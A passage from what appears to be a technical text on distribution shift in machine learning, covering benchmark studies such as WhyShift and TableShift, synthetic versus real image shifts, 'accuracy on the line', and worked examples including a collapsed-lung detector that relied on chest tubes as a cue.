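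One method separates the causes of a loss in accuracy by comparing the two environments on the kinds of input that both contain. Suppose a predictor of income is wrong for 10% of office workers and 30% of farm workers in the source state, where 80% of people work in offices and the rest on farms. In the new state, only 40% work in offices, and the error rates are 20% for office workers and 30% for farm workers. The overall error rate rises from 14% to 26%. The method reweights both states to a shared mix, in which each group's weight is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares in the two states. Here the shared mix has 64% office workers, and the error rate on it is 17.2% in the source state and 23.6% in the new one. Because the mix is now the same in both states, the method attributes this gap of 6.4 points to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. It attributes the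 other 5.6 points of the rise to the changed mix of workers.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome caused over half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%). The pairs come from only five datasets and exclude smaller falls. Still, the result is strong evidence that a sweep over the inputs alone often misses the main cause of lost accuracy.

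They suspect missing variables are the reason. A census record gives a person's education and job but not the state of the local economy, so the same record can go with a different income elsewhere. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, gives the same explanation. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2025), an expanded version of the WhyShift study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift, across 172 pairs from eight datasets. Methods designed for robustness did no better in that study than ordinary ones.

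The results of another benchmark seem to conflict with WhyShift's. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks and found no clear link between the loss of accuracy and concept shift. The loss did grow with the change in outcome frequencies, with a correlation of about 0.7. But the two findings are partly compatible, because the studies classify shifts differently. As in the pneumonia example, a change in how common a disease is also changes what a given X-ray implies. TableShift measures such a change as label shift, while WhyShift would count part of it as a changed relation.

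The drop in accuracy also depends on the environments chosen. On income tasks based on census data, accuracy fell by only 1.25 points between regions in TableShift but by 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico in WhyShift. Both shifts are geographic, so that label alone is a poor guide to severity.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine newer models, pre-trained on many tables, on three of the TableShift tasks. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. It fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, and pre-training on real tables did not make the fall smaller. On the credit task, the unshifted test set has only 278 rows. Even with equal classes, an AUC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so small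 differences between models on this task mean little. Loza and colleagues describe this task as a label shift, but a pure label shift would leave AUC unchanged, so either something else changed as well or the fall is partly chance.

### Locating deployment on the axis

Unlabelled data from a new site can help show whether the site lies within the tested range. In the running example, the average of X₁X₂ equals the gauge's slope θ. If the new site's average is 1.5, its slope appears to lie between the sources at 1 and 2. With 400 unlabelled readings, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.14. The variance of X₂ provides a check, since a slope of 1.5 implies a variance of 2 × 1.5² + 1 = 5.5.

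Even if both figures match, the site could differ in a way that the sweep held fixed. For example, the gauge might have a slope of 1, as in the first source, but outcomes at this site might vary 50% more, so that Y = 1.5(X₁ + ε_Y). The inputs would then have exactly the same distribution as with a slope of 1.5 and ordinary outcomes, but the risks would be very different.

| What changed at the site | Pooled predictor | X₁ |
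|---|---|---|
| Gauge slope is 1.5 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Slope is 1, outcomes vary 50% more | 1.22 | 2.50 |

No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, and the flat curve of X₁ in a sweep over θ does not reveal a risk of 2.5. Thirty labelled outcomes would usually be enough to tell the cases apart, because the pooled predictor's estimated risk would be 0.32 in one and 1.22 in the other, with standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.31. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a small labelled sample from the new environment helps a great deal.

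With many inputs, an experimenter needs a more general measure of distance. *TabMF* (2026) computes one from a neural network's representation of whole datasets. Across nine TableShift tasks, this distance ranked the shifts in nearly the same order as the published accuracy losses (rank correlation 0.93). Nine tasks is a small sample, but the distance could help in choosing the range of a sweep. If data from the place of use are further from the sources than the last point on the grid, the sweep probably stopped too early. A smaller distance does not guarantee that the sweep covers the place of use, because the data there may differ from the sources in a way the sweep did not vary.

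Other methods try to predict accuracy itself from unlabelled data. Some use a classifier's confidence and others use the agreement between classifiers, according to a 2024 survey by Yu and colleagues. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets whose subpopulations carry a strong spurious correlation. On a set of pictures split by object category, which creates no such correlation, the predicted and actual accuracies had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. These methods therefore seem least reliable for the kind of shift that parameter sweeps over spurious features are meant to test.

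### Artificial snow and real photographs

An early study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak guide to robustness to shifts that arise naturally between collections of photographs. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts.

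Later work supports the importance of training data. CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, had seemed far more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained some CLIP models only on natural photographs and others only on renditions such as drawings. Their performance on the kind of image they had not seen dropped to about the level of ImageNet networks. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness probably came from training on both kinds.

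Image generators have made artificial shifts look more realistic. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated shifts with real ones using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object with labels for individual weather conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on its training images, then tested it on the real weather photographs and on generated fog, rain and snow of increasing strength.

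Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most steeply for fog, but it remained higher than on the real photographs. The team attributes this gap to other difficulties in the photographs, such as poor image quality, different image sizes and noise, and presents some evidence in a supplement. If the team is right, the generated images measure the effect of weather better, while the photographs give a better idea of accuracy in use.

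The result has other possible explanations. The generated weather may be milder than the real weather. The filter that removes unrecognisable images may also discard some difficult but valid ones, which would raise accuracy. A useful further test would be to reduce the quality of clear-weather photographs by the same amount. If accuracy fell to the level of the weather photographs, quality would explain most of the gap.

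In either case, a user cannot match the photographs' accuracy to a point on the generated curve and conclude that real snow corresponds to a scale of, say, 2.3. The team also warns that the generator has its own biases, so a model may fail on the generated images for reasons other than the intended shift. Still, training a ResNet-50 further on these images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a separate collection of renditions, by more than 10%.

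In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) deliberately constructed a classifier with an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. They used 32,200 images from four generators, made as counterparts to real ImageNet pictures. They also proved that if a generator does not cover part of the real distribution, no test on its output can rule out this kind of failure in that part. Among ordinarily trained networks, however, error rates on generated and real images were positively correlated. Generated images are therefore reasonable for a first comparison of ordinary networks, but a claim about accuracy in deployment still needs real ones.

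### When source accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

In many datasets, predictors that are more accurate in the source setting also tend to be more accurate under shift. When researchers plot each model's accuracy under shift against its accuracy in the source setting, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Where this pattern holds closely, a sweep would add little to the choice between predictors.

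Liu and colleagues checked this pattern for 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. The last column shows the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that a straight line explains.

| Shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxis, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
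| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well only in the last two rows, where the changed mix of inputs causes most of the accuracy loss. The team created the last shift artificially by drawing 80% of the source data from younger Californians and 80% of the test data from older ones. This shift lowered accuracy about as much as the move to Puerto Rico did, but the two losses have different causes, so a model chosen by a sweep over age may be a poor choice for Puerto Rico. The share in the third column does not fully explain how well the line fits, since the fit is better for the taxi data than for the accident data even though the taxi data have the larger share.

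TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy without shift (source accuracy) and accuracy under shift, but that figure combines 15 tasks. Suppose every model scores about 90% on one task and 60% on another, both before and after a shift. The combined correlation would be nearly perfect, even if source accuracy didn't help in choosing between models on either task. Loza and colleagues also report that models with better source performance generally did better under shift, yet on the credit task the two TabICL models scored highest under shift with only moderate source scores.

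Higher source accuracy can also go with lower test accuracy. On Colored MNIST, a predictor that follows colour on a random share q of the images and shape on the rest has an accuracy of 75% + 10q points on the pooled sources and 75% − 65q points at p = 0.9. As q rises, each extra point of source accuracy comes with a loss of 6.5 points at p = 0.9. For a test environment with colour disagreement p, the slope of test accuracy against source accuracy is (0.25 − p)/0.10, which is 0.5 at p = 0.2, zero at p = 0.25 and negative beyond that. A benchmark with one test environment gives only one of these slopes, but a sweep over p also shows where the slope changes sign.

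Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found a similar reversal in networks trained on noisy labels. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, with a spurious link between the region and the type of object. When half the training labels were subject to noise and the networks memorised all of them, networks with higher source accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. Without label noise, or when the networks did not memorise all the labels, the relation between the two accuracies stayed positive. On their version of Colored MNIST, the relation turned negative only at the higher levels of label noise.

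To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a linear classifier gives an item a score of +1 from the relevant features, where any positive total is correct, and also puts a weight of 0.02 on each of 100 irrelevant features. If the irrelevant features vary independently around zero with variance 1, their total contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the classifier rarely makes a mistake. A shift that moves each of them by one unit in the harmful direction lowers the score by 2 and makes the answer wrong. In the team's linear simulations, more training data improved source accuracy but, when labels were noisy, reduced accuracy under shift because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

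Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many standard benchmarks do not test what researchers use them to test. They derived conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, so good results on those datasets are poor evidence that a model ignores spurious features.

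Whether this makes a benchmark faulty depends on its purpose. A benchmark with accuracy on the line may work well for predicting how models will do on another ordinary collection of photographs. Testing whether models rely on a particular spurious feature requires changing how that feature relates to the outcome, and a controlled sweep can guarantee that change.

Benchmarks that look harmless may also contain the harmful cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets of common benchmarks for subsets in which better source accuracy predicts worse accuracy under shift. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. A search could find some such subsets by chance, but the examples in each one also shared a recognisable meaning, which makes chance a less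 likely explanation. A subset like this can suggest a new axis for a sweep.

### How often each environment occurs

Even a sweep along the right axis can favour the wrong predictor if its score doesn't weight environments by how often they occur. In the earlier example, where faulty gauges stopped responding, X₁ had the lower average risk only when more than 59% of gauges had failed. If installers instead connected the faulty gauges backwards, giving them a slope of −2, that threshold would drop to about 15%. An even grid from −2 to 2 favours X₁, but if only one gauge in twenty is reversed and the rest have a slope of 2, the pooled predictor has an average risk of 0.50, half that of X₁.

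An axis that nobody tests contributes nothing to any score. Wibowo and colleagues divided the interaction between a learning agent and its environment into five parts that can change. None of the studies they selected for this comparison had tested a change in how the agent observes its surroundings or in how its chosen actions are carried out. A robot's camera can get dirty and its motors can wear, but those studies give no direct evidence of how well the methods would work under such conditions.

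### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The shift that harms a model in deployment can differ from the ones a sweep would normally vary. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis, and the model had learned to use the tube as a cue. It could therefore miss undiagnosed and untreated patients, who need it most.

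Suppose such a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs when a tube is visible and 60% when there is none. If 80% of the positive test images show a tube, the model detects 88% of all cases in the test. Among undiagnosed patients, none of whom have a tube, it detects 60%.

A sweep over noise, contrast or rotation leaves the tube in the picture, so the curve could stay reassuringly flat near 88%. The useful axis is the share of positive images that show a tube. The detection rate changes linearly with that share, so testing images with and without tubes separately is enough to draw the line. But this requires a record of which images show a tube, which ordinary diagnostic labels do not include. Asking which features of an image would be missing before diagnosis could have suggested this axis in advance.

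This evidence comes from a dataset, not from a hospital using the model. A record of actual use would also show how many patients the model missed and what happened to them. The evidence on the sepsis model in the previous section is closer to such a record, because its second dataset came from another hospital. The relevant difference there was how often doctors ordered a laboratory test. A sweep could have varied that rate, although nobody could have known the second hospital's rate beforehand.

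### Conclusions that need fewer premises

Some conclusions from a sweep hold whatever happens in deployment. One bad environment refutes a general claim of robustness if the claim covers that environment and the error is too large to be chance. For example, if a manufacturer says that the pooled predictor works with any gauge, the predictor's risk of 3.12 at θ = −1 disproves the claim. The failure matters less if installers rarely reverse a gauge, but the claim is still false.

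A sweep can also show how a predictor depends on an input, because the experimenter knows what changed. In the running example, the coefficient of θ² in the risk is 2b², where b is the weight on the gauge. A measured coefficient of 0.32 means b is either 0.4 or −0.4. The curve's minimum of 0.24 at θ = 2 is possible only with the positive value. The experimenter can therefore work out the size and direction of the dependence without looking inside the predictor. Similarly, the comparison between the pooled predictor and X₁ holds for the stated family of environments, even if no real site belongs to it.

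Field data are often worse at identifying causes than a controlled test, which can change one thing at a time. California and Puerto Rico, for example, differ in their economies, job markets and costs of living. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and income had changed most among college graduates in business and education jobs, but the data alone do not show which of these differences was responsible.

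*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which varying two features separately showed that errors that seemed to come from grass came mostly from empty plates. An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates in the grass produced by an image generator. Nearly all of those plates were empty, while plates in ImageNet usually hold food, so either feature could have caused the errors. The team then adapted the generator to ImageNet's own plates and varied each feature on its own. Accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates, 75% on plates in the grass and 6% on empty plates.

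To check this, the team photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The photographs confirmed that the missing food was the problem. Field photographs could not have separated the effect of the missing food from that of the grass if every plate on grass was also empty. The team's first test had the same flaw, even though it used a generator and seemed to change only the background.
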